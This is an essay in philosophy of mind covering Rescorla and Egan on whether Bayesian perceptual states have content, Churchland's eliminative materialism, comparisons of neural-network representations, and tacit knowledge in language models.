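In *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (2020), Edgar Walker, R. James Cotton and colleagues tested whether the brain uses a neural measure of uncertainty. They trained monkeys to sort striped patterns into two categories by orientation. Both categories had the same average orientation, but orientations varied more in one than in the other, so a pattern far from the average probably belonged to the more variable category.

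In this task, the best cutoff between the categories depends on how uncertain the monkey is about the orientation. Suppose the two categories are equally common, and the narrow one has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the wide one 15. If the monkey's measurement of orientation has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it should choose the wide category when the measurement is more than about 6 degrees from the average. If the measurement's standard deviation is 10 degrees, the cutoff should be about 13 degrees, because a noisy measurement can easily be far from the average even when the pattern belongs to the narrow category. A monkey that used only its best estimate of orientation would have to use the same cutoff however uncertain it was.

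The researchers recorded from many neurons in the primary visual cortex and trained an artificial network to recover a likelihood function over orientation from the spikes on each trial. They then predicted the monkey's choices using either the whole function, including its width on that trial, or a version whose centre varied but whose width was fixed. The whole function predicted choices better, even after the researchers accounted for the true orientation. They made the comparison separately at each level of contrast, so a rule that merely used a different decision boundary for faint images would not explain the result. Random fluctuations in the neurons' activity changed the width of the decoded likelihood, and the monkey's choices changed with it.

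This is much stronger evidence than good behaviour alone, because it connects choices to an internal quantity that the researchers measured independently. It does not show that the quantity causes the choices, since attention might affect both the spikes and the decision. Nobody artificially widened the likelihood to see whether the monkey moved its line, an experiment that is much easier in a transformer. The monkeys were also trained extensively with rewards, so they could have learned a direct mapping from spike patterns to choices that happens to be sensitive to uncertainty. The researchers decoded only a likelihood, which is one of the states that a Bayesian model posits.

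Evidence for the rest is harder to find. Haefner (2025), in *Metamers and Mixtures*, explains that a test on neural data depends on two hypotheses, one about which variable the neurons encode and another about how they encode beliefs about it. If the test fails, either hypothesis may be wrong. He and his colleagues propose finding different stimuli that should produce the same posterior and checking whether the neurons respond to them in the same way. This check does not require first deciding between population codes and sampling.

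Judgements of confidence are another way to look for a posterior. A person who has one should use it both to decide what they see and to judge how likely that decision is to be right, so the prior should influence both. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, a conference abstract from the University of Texas at Austin, suggests that the prior does not influence confidence. If the finding holds up, the brain may track how noisy its measurements are, as the monkey experiment suggests, without forming a single posterior that all its later decisions share.

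## Do those states have to be about the world?

Even if people have an internal state that works as a slow-speed prior, and the monkeys' visual cortex keeps a measure of uncertainty that later processes use, what these states are about (their content) may play no part in explaining behaviour. A gear turns its neighbour because of its teeth, and these states may likewise have their effects because of their physical structure, whatever they are about. Frances Egan holds roughly this view. Rescorla thinks that Bayesian explanations would fail without content.

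### Rescorla's argument

Reconstructed in steps, his argument runs:

1. Psychologists use Bayesian models to explain outcomes such as illusions and overshooting, which they describe in terms of accuracy or success.
2. The models explain these outcomes by citing credal states.
3. Psychologists identify a credal state by the hypotheses that receive credence in it, and identify those hypotheses by what would make them true.
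4. So anyone who gives up talk of content can neither describe the outcomes nor cite the states that explain them.

Few people would dispute step 1. A person who stops after 5 metres has overshot only if she was aiming for somewhere nearer. But an explanation of an outcome need not use the terms in which the outcome is described. A loaf that doesn't rise has failed only by a baker's standards, but a chemist can explain why it didn't rise without mentioning anyone's standards. Rescorla also considers an opponent who describes the outcome only as the person stopping at 5 metres. He replies that the Bayesian model explains this too, still in terms of a prior about speed. So the argument depends mainly on step 3.

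Rescorla supports step 3 by pointing out that the mathematics doesn't specify what a prior is about. In the simplified navigation model, the prior was proportional to exp(−v²/8), but the same curve could describe a prior that favours short distances, or small values of any other quantity that varies along a single dimension. Readers learn that v is the traveller's speed from the text around the equation, and Rescorla argues that this text is an essential part of the theory. He also uses the example of the prior that light comes from overhead. This prior leads people to misjudge shapes lit from below, an explanation that makes sense only to someone who knows that the prior concerns lighting.

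A curve, then, is not enough to identify a prior, but what is missing might be something other than content. Even if a prior about speed and a prior about distance had the same curve, they would play different causal roles in the brain, since different signals would feed into them and they would affect different actions. An opponent can use these roles to tell the two apart.

### What credences attach to

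If content identifies a prior, we should be able to say what the prior assigns credences to. Andrey Kolmogorov's standard version of probability theory leaves this open, because it assigns probabilities to sets of "outcomes", and an outcome can be anything. Rescorla offers three candidates for outcomes. The first is possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. The hypothesis that the traveller's speed is between 0.7 and 0.9 metres per second is then the set of worlds in which it is. The second is physical magnitudes, which makes the hypothesis the set of speeds in that range. The third is mental representations, which makes it something like the set of representations that attribute such a speed. He leans towards the third but does not defend it here.

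All three have difficulties. A set of speeds does not specify whose speeds they are, so a prior about one's own speed and a prior about an approaching car's would have the same objects. Possible worlds avoid this problem, but they merge any two hypotheses that are true in exactly the same worlds. Someone who is bad at multiplication might be sure that a jar holds twelve dozen beans and doubt that it holds 144. Merging such hypotheses hardly matters for a visual system, though it may matter for conscious belief.

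Mental representations allow finer distinctions, but there may not be enough of them. Speed varies continuously, so the model needs more outcomes than even an endless list could hold. A digital computer's possible states would all fit on such a list. Rescorla points out that a digital system can still encode a bell curve over all speeds by storing its mean and variance. This helps less if the outcomes are themselves the system's representations, because a bell curve cannot be defined over a list of outcomes, however long. At least one outcome on the list would need a credence above zero, and a bell curve gives every exact value a credence of zero. He could reply that the brain is not digital or that the model is an idealisation, and he regards both options as open.

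He holds that on all three interpretations, the hypotheses are defined by their accuracy conditions or by something that contributes to those conditions. This is less clear for magnitudes. A speed is neither true nor false, and an opponent could say that theorists use sets of speeds to label internal states, much as they use numbers to label temperatures.

### The units argument

Rescorla's other argument concerns the numbers in a Bayesian model. An object that moves at 10 metres per second also moves at about 32.8 feet per second. It has one speed, but the number for that speed depends on a convention about units.

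The same is true of a whole prior. The bell curve in the navigation model has a standard deviation of 2 in metres per second and about 6.6 in feet per second. Its height at zero is about 0.20 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. But both curves represent the same credal state. On either one, for example, the credence that the traveller is moving at less than 2 metres per second, forwards or backwards, is about 0.68.

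Rescorla concludes that the curve is a tool for picking out the credal state, and that only the state is psychologically real. Saying that a navigator "estimates a speed of 5" explains nothing until one knows whether the units are metres or feet. He argues that the speed the estimate represents does the explaining. He directs the argument at Egan, who gives mathematical description the role that Rescorla gives to content.

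### Content as a gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), Egan illustrates her view with a device that adds. A theorist labels the device's physical states with numbers. The device computes addition if the states labelled 2 and 3 cause it to enter the state labelled 5, and likewise for other pairs. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents. She distinguishes them from cognitive content, which concerns the things a system deals with in its surroundings. The device would add in the same way whether it totalled distances in a navigation system or prices in a till.

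A computational theory, as she describes it, specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, along with the algorithm and the internal structures involved. It also includes an "ecological component" of facts about how internal states normally correlate with things in the environment. She holds that this is enough to explain why an organism succeeds or fails. She places cognitive content in an informal gloss on the theory. The gloss helps researchers connect the theory with the ability they set out to explain, such as seeing where things are, and keep track of what is happening inside the system. It can also stand in for a mechanism they have not yet found.

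Place cells are neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular location, and neuroscientists say that they represent that location. According to Egan, the theoretical achievement was finding out what the cells respond to and how they affect the rat's behaviour. She thinks that saying they represent the location is convenient but adds nothing of theoretical significance. In her view, the vehicles of representation, here the cells, are real and have real effects, and only their content depends on the theorist's purposes.

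One of Egan's reasons is that the natural facts often don't determine a single content. A frog flicks out its tongue when a certain internal state occurs, and this state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Philosophers have defended each of these as the state's content. Egan thinks the right choice depends on the question being studied. "Fly" suits a study of the frog's place in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" suits a study of how its visual system works.

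Human navigation raises a similar problem. The participants in the 2018 steering experiment could judge their motion only from optic flow, so presumably their bodies stayed still while the scene moved. If a participant's estimate of 0.8 metres per second was about her speed over the ground, it was much too high. The researchers would call it too low, because they compare it with the simulated speed. That comparison suits their purposes, as Egan would say. Rescorla could answer that the state is about self-motion both in and out of the laboratory, and that virtual reality produces a large illusion of self-motion, with a smaller bias in perceived speed.

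Orlandi (2026), reviewing Egan's book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds the argument from indeterminacy unpersuasive. Our inability to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not imply that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. This seems right, since the facts about frogs rule out "stock prices" under any research programme. But if those facts are compatible with several candidates, a theorist who wants exactly one still has to choose.

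### Overshooting without content

Rescorla complains that Egan never shows, for even one Bayesian model, how to identify credal states without mentioning what they represent. The simplified navigator gives some idea of how she might. Seeing the target sets a threshold in the brain, and the person stops when a running total reaches it. A target 4 metres away sets the threshold at 4 in some internal unit. Moving at 1 metre per second raises the total by only 0.8 per second, because an internal process scales the signal down. The amount of scaling depends on two other internal quantities, one that varies with the noise in the signal and one that past experience of movement has set. The person therefore stops after 5 metres, as before.

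This description mentions speeds and distances only as causes and correlates of internal states, which Egan's ecological component allows. It doesn't imply that any state is about a speed, or is inaccurate. It measures the threshold and the running total in the same unit because the brain compares them, though a representationalist may suspect that this tacitly treats both as being about distance. The person overshoots because a metre seen and a metre travelled change the two quantities by different amounts.

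A better argument for the representationalist is that one content can explain a range of things. Suppose the same internal quantity also responds to signals from the inner ear, and affects what the person says about her speed and when she reaches for a passing handrail. A theorist who takes the quantity to be an estimate of her speed would expect related errors in all of these, but a theorist with a separate causal account of each would not, until further work showed that one quantity was involved in them all. Egan can accept this, since she already says that attributions of content guide the search for mechanisms. If these attributions both guide research and unify its results, whether they are still only a gloss depends partly on what one counts as an explanation.

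### From 2015 to 2024

Rescorla argued in 2015 that Bayesian models use content to identify both what they explain and what explains it, and that their mathematical functions are artefacts of our units of measurement. Egan replied in 2020 that current Bayesian models are not committed to representations. On her definition, a theory posits a representation only if it posits a vehicle and assigns it a content. She thinks Bayesian models leave out the vehicles because they do not describe the system's causal organisation.

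Rescorla answers that the models plainly posit internal states, since a Bayesian model of perception places a prior, a likelihood and a posterior between the stimulus and the estimate. He attributes to Egan the general doctrine that computational models mention only inputs and outputs. This is unfair, because the sentence he quotes from her goes on to list algorithms, structures and processes. He is right about what she says of Bayesian models, but there the two seem to mean different things by positing a state. For Rescorla, a model need only include a state with a certain content and certain effects. Egan also wants an account of the structure that produces those effects. Experiments such as the one on the monkeys' visual cortex have begun to provide that account, so her reply may not hold for long.

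Egan also found the point about units puzzling. She thought Rescorla's complaint was like supposing that anyone who says a device adds is committed to the decimal system, which they are not. The analogy is inexact, because the decimal numeral 10 and the binary numeral 1010 name the same number, whereas 10 and 32.8 are different numbers that give the same speed in metres and feet per second. Rescorla replied in 2024 that the mathematical description of the credal states depends on convention, but Bayes' theorem itself does not. He agreed that the mind often computes something close to the posterior.

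He is right that a change of units can change the function. If a navigator's prior is centred on 1 metre per second, with the same weights as before, the navigator turns a measurement m into an estimate of 0.8m + 0.2. In feet per second, the formula becomes 0.8m + 0.66, which is a different function. But this is a reason to state the theory in a way that does not depend on units, as physicists often do. For example, the estimate lies a fifth of the way from the measurement to the centre of the prior. That fraction comes from a ratio of variances, in which the units cancel.

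The units argument also does not establish by itself that the internal states have content. At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature, not the number, explains why it boils, yet the water represents nothing. The argument does show that a good explanation of overshooting will cite speeds rather than bare numbers. It leaves open whether those speeds are cited as causes and correlates of internal states or as what the states are about.

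A related argument seems better. An explanation of why water boils cites a temperature that the water actually has. But when a traveller moving at 1 metre per second has an estimate of 0.8, nothing in the scene need be moving at 0.8 metres per second. The theorist still describes the traveller's internal state using that speed, and the obvious explanation of the link is that the state represents the speed. Egan needs a different explanation. She could say that this kind of state normally occurs at 0.8 metres per second, but the idea of a normal cause is hard to apply here.

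### Egan's latest position

Egan has since become more deflationary about mathematical content. In slides for a talk, Egan (2018) held that computational theories take internal states to "literally represent" the arguments and values of a function, and recommended straightforward realism about these contents. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), which summarises her 2025 book, she sees little point in asking whether the structures really represent particular vectors. On her view, describing a mechanism as computing a function is justified because it captures the causal organisation, and that description brings with it talk of what the states represent. She now gives a pragmatic rationale for all attribution of content, including mathematical content.

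This brings Egan closer to Rescorla on units. Orlandi reports that the book compares a computational model to a scale of measurement. An object with a mass of seven grams has no special relation to the number seven, which is only the "numerical representative" of its mass. So neither philosopher thinks that the numbers are in the head. Without the numbers, Egan thinks that a causal organisation remains, while Rescorla thinks that a set of represented magnitudes does.

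Orlandi doubts that "mathematical content" counts as content, and adds that a realist will ask why the mapping from physical states to numbers predicts behaviour so well. The realist answers that the system really computes with vehicles that have content. Egan could reply that the mapping works because it captures the system's causal organisation, just as a scale of mass works because masses stand in ratios to one another.

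That reply requires a fact about which function the system computes. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, observes that this too can be indeterminate. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for true, and "or" if high voltage stands for false. Some philosophers let explanatory interests decide such cases. Shagrir thinks their positions are apparently not realist enough for Egan, and that she has yet to explain how she would decide the cases herself. If interests did decide them, what she calls the theory would depend on purposes much as the gloss does. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of her view "uneasy bedfellows".

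A reader of the précis raised a similar worry in the comments. Theorists begin with an ability they already describe in terms of content, and this description determines which correlations they treat as relevant, so he thought the distinction between theory and gloss could not be maintained. Egan agreed that the ability is described in terms of content, but denied that its explanation must be too. The case of the loaf suggests she is right about this. She also conceded that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic, which makes the distinction less sharp than her terminology implies.

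Egan's account of error is harder to defend. She says that a gloss lets theorists count a run of a process as accurate when a state has its normal cause, and as a mistake when it does not. Someone with a slow-speed prior who had always travelled at exactly 1 metre per second would typically respond to that speed with the state that Bayesians call an estimate of 0.8 metres per second. By the standard of normal causes, that person makes no mistake, yet they would overshoot every target. Egan could choose a different gloss, such as one based on how the brain compares the state with the remembered target. The example is equally awkward for a representationalist who thinks that a state is about whatever normally causes it.

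Even if Egan is right about cognitive science, that may not undermine ordinary talk about what people think. Chirimuuta argues in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal* that if scientific explanations are allowed to refer only to causal processes, their failure to account for our everyday notion of representation is not evidence against that notion.

### The enactivist reading

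Radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin want to explain perception and movement without appealing to content. They describe cognition as a continuing interaction between an embodied brain and its environment, and think accuracy conditions help explain only sophisticated communication with symbols. In a 2017 book, they applied this view to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain generates predictions of its own sensory input. In a typical model, each level of a network sends a signal to the level below, which compares the signal with its own activity and sends back the difference, called the "prediction error". With the right design, such a network approximates Bayesian inference.

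Hutto and Myin argue that a prediction of this kind need not make a claim about the world, so a mismatch need not show that a claim was false. If one signal is 12 spikes per second and the other is 10, they differ by 2 spikes per second, whatever the signals are about, if anything.

Rescorla agrees with Hutto and Myin about many of these signals. He sees no benefit in saying that the perceptual system represents its own input, which it merely receives, but he denies that this affects his position. Predictive processing is only one proposal about how neurons might carry out Bayesian inference, and he considers the evidence for it equivocal. More importantly, representationalists hold that the mind represents conditions in the environment and the body, such as the size of an object or the position of a hand. A network could compare signals without representing them and still have a prior about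 speed. He adds that Hutto and Myin barely mention priors and never mention posteriors.

This is a good answer to the argument from predictive processing, but it does not show that a prior has content, and enactivists can use the concession. If a network can subtract one signal from another without representing anything, they may ask why it could not also combine a measurement with a prior without representing anything. Rescorla answers that nobody could then explain overshooting, since he has no idea how an enactivist would interpret the slow-speed prior. The version with a threshold and a running total suggests that this is too pessimistic, although it relies on stable internal quantities, which enactivists may not welcome either.

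Enactivists argue more generally that correlations between internal states and the world do not add up to content, even when a state has the biological function of responding to what it correlates with. Egan lists the options this leaves open: giving up content, hoping that someone finds another natural basis for it, or accepting it as a basic feature of the world. Enactivists give up content, while Egan proposes to keep it but confine it to the gloss. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, a chapter written from the enactivist side, objects that her proposal removes the crucial motivation for positing mental representations.

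The objection is partly right. If content explains nothing, the need to explain behaviour is no reason to believe in it. That need is still a reason to believe in the vehicles, which Egan posits for their causal role. But she holds that only the assignment of content distinguishes a representation from a mere link in a causal chain. On her view, then, calling a vehicle a "representation" adds nothing to the causal explanation of what it does.

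## Churchland's proposal to replace beliefs with patterns of brain activity

Egan confines content to a gloss but doesn't reject beliefs, whereas Paul Churchland thinks science may well eliminate them. His *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) defines eliminative materialism as the thesis that our ordinary conception of the mind is a radically false theory, which a completed neuroscience will displace. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, James Cornman introduced the term "eliminative materialism" in 1968, though C. D. Broad had discussed and quickly rejected a similar view in 1925.

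### The argument of 1981

Churchland starts from the premise that ordinary people have an empirical theory of the mind, which philosophers call folk psychology. They use it to explain and predict what others do, and he thinks this requires at least rough laws. For example, someone who wants p, believes that q would bring p about, and is able to do q, will do q unless they have a conflicting desire or a better plan. He compares this with the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The psychological law is meant to hold for any propositions p and q, just as the physical law holds for any values of m and f. If folk psychology is a theory, it can be false. Introspection can't guarantee that it is true, just as watching the sky didn't guarantee that the heavens turn, though people in antiquity were certain that they could see it.

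He then argues that folk psychology fails to explain most of the mind. His examples include mental illness, sleep, differences in intelligence, perceptual illusions and the ability to catch a fly ball on the run. Learning is the most serious case. Infants and animals learn without language, and people have to learn how to form and store beliefs. Explaining learning as the storing of beliefs therefore assumes part of what needs to be explained.

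He also thinks the theory has stagnated. People once applied it to the wind, the sea and the moon, but over the last two or three thousand years they have restricted it almost entirely to the higher animals. Even there, he says, we explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. His final premise is that folk psychology fits badly with the rest of science, which he thinks is its worst failing. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience together give a coherent account of human beings that has no place for beliefs and desires.

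Churchland concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. He admits that these premises support no stronger conclusion, although elsewhere in the paper he calls the theory "quite probably" false. Someone could accept every premise and still think science is more likely to revise our idea of belief than to abandon it.

### Replies

Some critics deny that folk psychology is a theory. Bogdan (2015) holds that it is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to any particular design of the mind. This is surely partly right, since people also talk about beliefs to blame, excuse and persuade. But a practice can rest on false assumptions. The alchemists' theory of spirits was false, yet they had limited control over materials, which Churchland attributes mainly to skills they had learned as apprentices.

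The list of unexplained phenomena is less damaging to folk psychology than it looks. Clark points out in *Dealing in Futures* that folk psychology may never have been meant to explain learning, and the same could be said of sleep. A theory of tides is no worse for not explaining earthquakes. Illusions are harder to set aside, because they make things seem different from how they are, and folk psychology does deal with how things seem to people.

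Psychologists built on folk psychology, which counts against the charge that it stagnated. Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who argued for a conditional form of eliminativism in 1990, note that nearly all psychological models of memory for propositions fitted the ordinary conception of belief before the rise of neural-network models. One family of these earlier models, in the style of Collins and Quillian (1972), gives each remembered proposition its own node in a web of labelled links. Psychologists could use such models to predict how quickly and accurately people would answer questions. Folk psychology was therefore not barren, although Churchland might say that the credit belongs to the memory models and not to folk psychology.

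*What Price Neurophilosophy?* responds to the objection that folk psychology fits poorly with neuroscience by comparing folk psychology with classical genetics. Classical genetics does not reduce to molecular genetics, but that is no reason to eliminate it, so a similar failure would not by itself count against beliefs. Churchland could reply that molecular biology at least shows roughly what genes are made of, whereas he saw nothing in neuroscience that looked like a belief. He was writing in 1981 about what neuroscience would eventually find, so this part of the dispute depends on evidence that neither side had.

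Functionalists defend folk psychology by defining a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, so that a brain and a computer could share a belief despite having nothing physical in common. On this view, no discovery about neurons could show that there are no beliefs. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have defended the spirit of mercury in the same way, by defining it as whatever disposes a substance to shine, melt when heated and combine with similar substances. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a functional definition is enough to protect beliefs from being rejected, but it does not show that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy. Churchland also allows that the correct theory of cognition may itself be functional.

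Others, including Daniel Dennett, stress that folk psychology sets a standard of rationality, so people's lapses do not refute it. Churchland replies that the regularities in folk psychology depend on logical relations between propositions, much as the gas law depends on arithmetical relations between numbers. Nobody thinks the gas law is a standard that gases ought to meet. In his view, we treat the psychological regularities as norms because we happen to value most of them.

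The best-known objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. According to this objection, an assertion is meaningful only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If Churchland is right, he has no beliefs or intentions, so his statement of the theory is meaningless and cannot be true. He replies that the objection depends on a theory of meaning that relies on beliefs, whose existence is in dispute. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century vitalist argues that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must lack it, and must therefore be dead and unable to deny anything.

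The parallel with vitalism is fair, and it answers the charge that eliminativism is incoherent. But opponents of vitalism eventually had another account of what makes something alive, and an eliminativist needs a comparable account of what makes an assertion meaningful. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, reports that Churchland later questioned whether truth is the main aim of cognition. The aim may instead be ever finer control of behaviour, in which case the truth of sentences would not be the best measure of how well a brain is doing. This suggestion could lead to an account of meaning, but it does not yet provide one.

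### Representation without beliefs

The 1981 paper argues only against representations with the content of a sentence and leaves room for others, though Rescorla cites it as an example of opposition to representation. In one future Churchland imagines, scientists describe a person's mental state as a "solid" in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sentence the person would assert is a one-dimensional projection of it, like a shadow on a wall. The sentence carries real information about the state but leaves most of it out. By Churchland's rough estimate, spoken English carries fewer than 500 bits per second, while the roughly 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain can carry at least 200 million.

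Churchland gave *Activation vectors versus propositional attitudes* (1992) the subtitle "how the brain represents reality". An eliminativist about beliefs can therefore still hold that the brain is full of representations. Rescorla and the later Churchland disagree about what kind of representations brains have, which is a much narrower disagreement than Rescorla has with the enactivists.

According to Clark, the Churchlands distinguish two ways to assign content to a state. Translational content comes from mapping a whole system of states onto a human language, so that each state corresponds to a sentence. Calibrational content requires only that the state reliably indicates some feature, as the height of the alcohol in a thermometer indicates temperature. Clark thinks that without sentences in the head, theorists will mostly have to assign content to the brain's subsystems by calibration.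 Calibration alone makes a state a representation only in the weaker sense in which a tree ring represents rainfall.

### The sonar network

Churchland's favourite example is an artificial network that R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in the 1980s to tell undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. The network receives each echo as 60 numbers, each giving the energy in a different frequency band. These numbers feed into a middle layer of units, called hidden units, which feeds into two output units, one for mines and one for rocks. After training, the correct output unit usually responds more strongly than the other.

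The activations of the hidden units for a given echo can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Suppose, with invented values, that there are only two hidden units, and that after training the mine echoes cluster around (0.9, 0.2) and the rock echoes around (0.2, 0.7). A new echo that produces (0.8, 0.3) lies about 0.14 from the centre of the mine cluster and 0.72 from the centre of the rock cluster, so the network classifies it as a mine. Churchland regards the centre of each cluster as something like a prototype, and the region around it as the network's nearest equivalent of a concept. On this view, which philosophers call state-space semantics, what a point represents depends on where it lies relative to other points, and points that lie close together have similar content.

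Clark thinks the network is too simple to believe that it has detected a mine, but not because it lacks sentences. A program that used explicit rules and could only sort echoes into mines and rocks would be no better a candidate for having that belief.

McCauley describes two levels of explanation in Churchland's account. Learning changes the connection weights, so a theory of conceptual change needs them. The way the weights divide activation space into regions explains why different people respond alike. No two people have the same synapses, but Churchland thinks they can divide their activation spaces in much the same way. Colour is one of his examples. If two colours look more like each other than either looks like a third, their points in the brain's colour space should be closer to each other than either is to the third colour's point.

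### Can different networks share a concept?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that comparing different people's concepts in this way makes no sense. On Churchland's view, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. For two people to have the same space, its dimensions must mean the same thing in both. But deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing raises the problem of sameness of meaning again, which state-space semantics was supposed to solve. For example, if one network has three hidden units and another has ten, a point in the first network's space has three coordinates and a point in the second's has ten, and nothing determines which coordinates correspond.

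One solution is to compare the distances between points instead of their coordinates, which doesn't require deciding what any unit stands for. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) give both networks the same inputs and measure the distance between every pair of points within each network. For m inputs, that gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose one network places red at (0.1, 0.1), yellow at (0.4, 0.1) and purple at (0.1, 0.5). The distances are 0.3 from red to yellow, 0.4 from red to purple and 0.5 from yellow to purple. A second network has three hidden units and places the same colours at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Its distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the correlation is exactly 1.

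Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 measurements of light from colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In their first experiment, every network had three hidden units. They presented the samples in four formats, which they compare to the sense organs of different species. Three formats encoded the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths in different ways. The fourth, called "sequential", gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. They trained five networks on each format. The correlation between networks trained on the same format was always above 0.87, and it was above 0.8 across the three formats that encoded light.

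In the second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934. The correlation between a network's hidden layer and its input was much lower, averaging 0.232 for networks that received the light measurements, so the hidden units had not simply copied the input.

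This answers Fodor and Lepore's claim that the comparison is impossible, but it leaves open how similar the networks are. All the networks had learned to give the same five answers, and any two that grouped each colour into a tight cluster, with the clusters equally far apart, would correlate almost perfectly however else they differed. Laakso and Cottrell say that the structures match when the networks agree on the categories.

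The most telling comparison is between the light measurements and the sequential format, which differ more than any other formats in the study. A network with sequential input has no information about light, but it can still do the task because the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. In the second experiment, the similarity largely disappeared, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between these networks and those trained on light. Laakso and Cottrell put this down mostly to shorter training, but the comparison is also the nearest in the study to the case that Fodor and Lepore had in mind. The low correlation could also be a success for the measure, since a network that sorts catalogue numbers arguably shouldn't count as having our concept of red.

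Neuroscientists use much the same method to compare brains with computer models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend it partly because there is no obvious way to match a model's units with recorded neurons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similarity scores can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism. This could happen with a vision model that Budding (2025) describes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, which classified pictures of horses correctly only because every horse picture in its data carried a watermark. A watermark detector and a horse detector would group those pictures in the same way and could get a high similarity score.

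Researchers have since asked whether much larger networks develop similar representations even when trained on different tasks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they grow more capable because they approach a shared statistical model of the world. They gave pictures to vision models and captions of the same pictures to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the best scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this indicates real agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

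In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported a way to translate between the embeddings of different text models, which are the lists of numbers that the models assign to passages of text. The method needs no matched pairs of passages, whereas Laakso and Cottrell had to know which input had produced each point before they could compare distances. It also makes Fodor and Lepore's worry look less serious in practice, at least for models that learn from similar bodies of human writing. Neither result explains what makes a point represent mines, because even if two networks had exactly the same geometry, the same distances might also fit some other set of things in the world.

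### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues give a different argument against beliefs. They argue that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have content, and cause behaviour and other beliefs. "Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. It follows that a person can have a belief without using it. In one of their examples, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back by train, so Clouseau could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about which of the two beliefs Clouseau actually used.

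They then trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was consistently above 0.9 for true propositions and below 0.1 for false ones. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases (numbers added to a unit's total), and all sixteen judgements depend on these 73 numbers. Ramsey and colleagues say that no part of the network represents any one proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular representation played a causal role. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth. Many of its weights and biases differed from the first network's, but none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. They conclude that if the best models of human memory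 turn out to be like this, there are no beliefs.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but doubts that people gain and lose beliefs one at a time. For example, someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something. Her main objection is that a state can be a cause without occupying a separate part of the system. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in genetics, but the complex of molecules that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry, and nobody concludes from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease. She thinks folk psychology includes no claim about how the brain realises beliefs.

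Egan is right that Ramsey and colleagues needed an argument for this step and gave none. But geneticists can tell whether someone carries the gene without waiting to see whether the disease develops, and they know what would happen if the gene were absent. If the network can contain a belief that is present but idle, as Clouseau's might be, there must be a comparable way to tell that belief apart from the rest. Clark avoids this difficulty by denying that a belief is a state of any subsystem. For him, to say that someone believes the hotel is closed is to describe the whole person's pattern of actual and possible behaviour. Discoveries about networks then don't threaten beliefs, but it is harder to see how one of two beliefs, rather than the other, could have caused an action.

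### Tacit knowledge in language models

An experimenter could test whether a belief is separate from others by changing it and seeing what else changes. Budding uses evidence of this kind to argue that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have tacit knowledge. She takes the notion from the philosopher Martin Davies, who meant it to cover cases between a system storing a rule explicitly and its behaviour merely fitting the rule.

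Davies sets three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, inputs that call on the same piece of information must pass through a common internal cause, which he calls causal systematicity. If a network answers "Paris" to many different questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, a single mechanism should produce all of those answers, rather than a memorised list of questions and answers. Third, those inputs must share some property that leads them to that mechanism. Davies thought that networks could not meet the third condition because they encode the same word differently in different contexts. For example, "coffee" produces different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the condition does not require an identical property. Language models assign similar vectors to words with similar meanings, which can be enough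 to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

Her evidence for a common cause comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered weights in one of its middle layers so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change usually carried over to paraphrases of the sentence and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had relied on a memorised list, changing one entry would not have affected the paraphrases.

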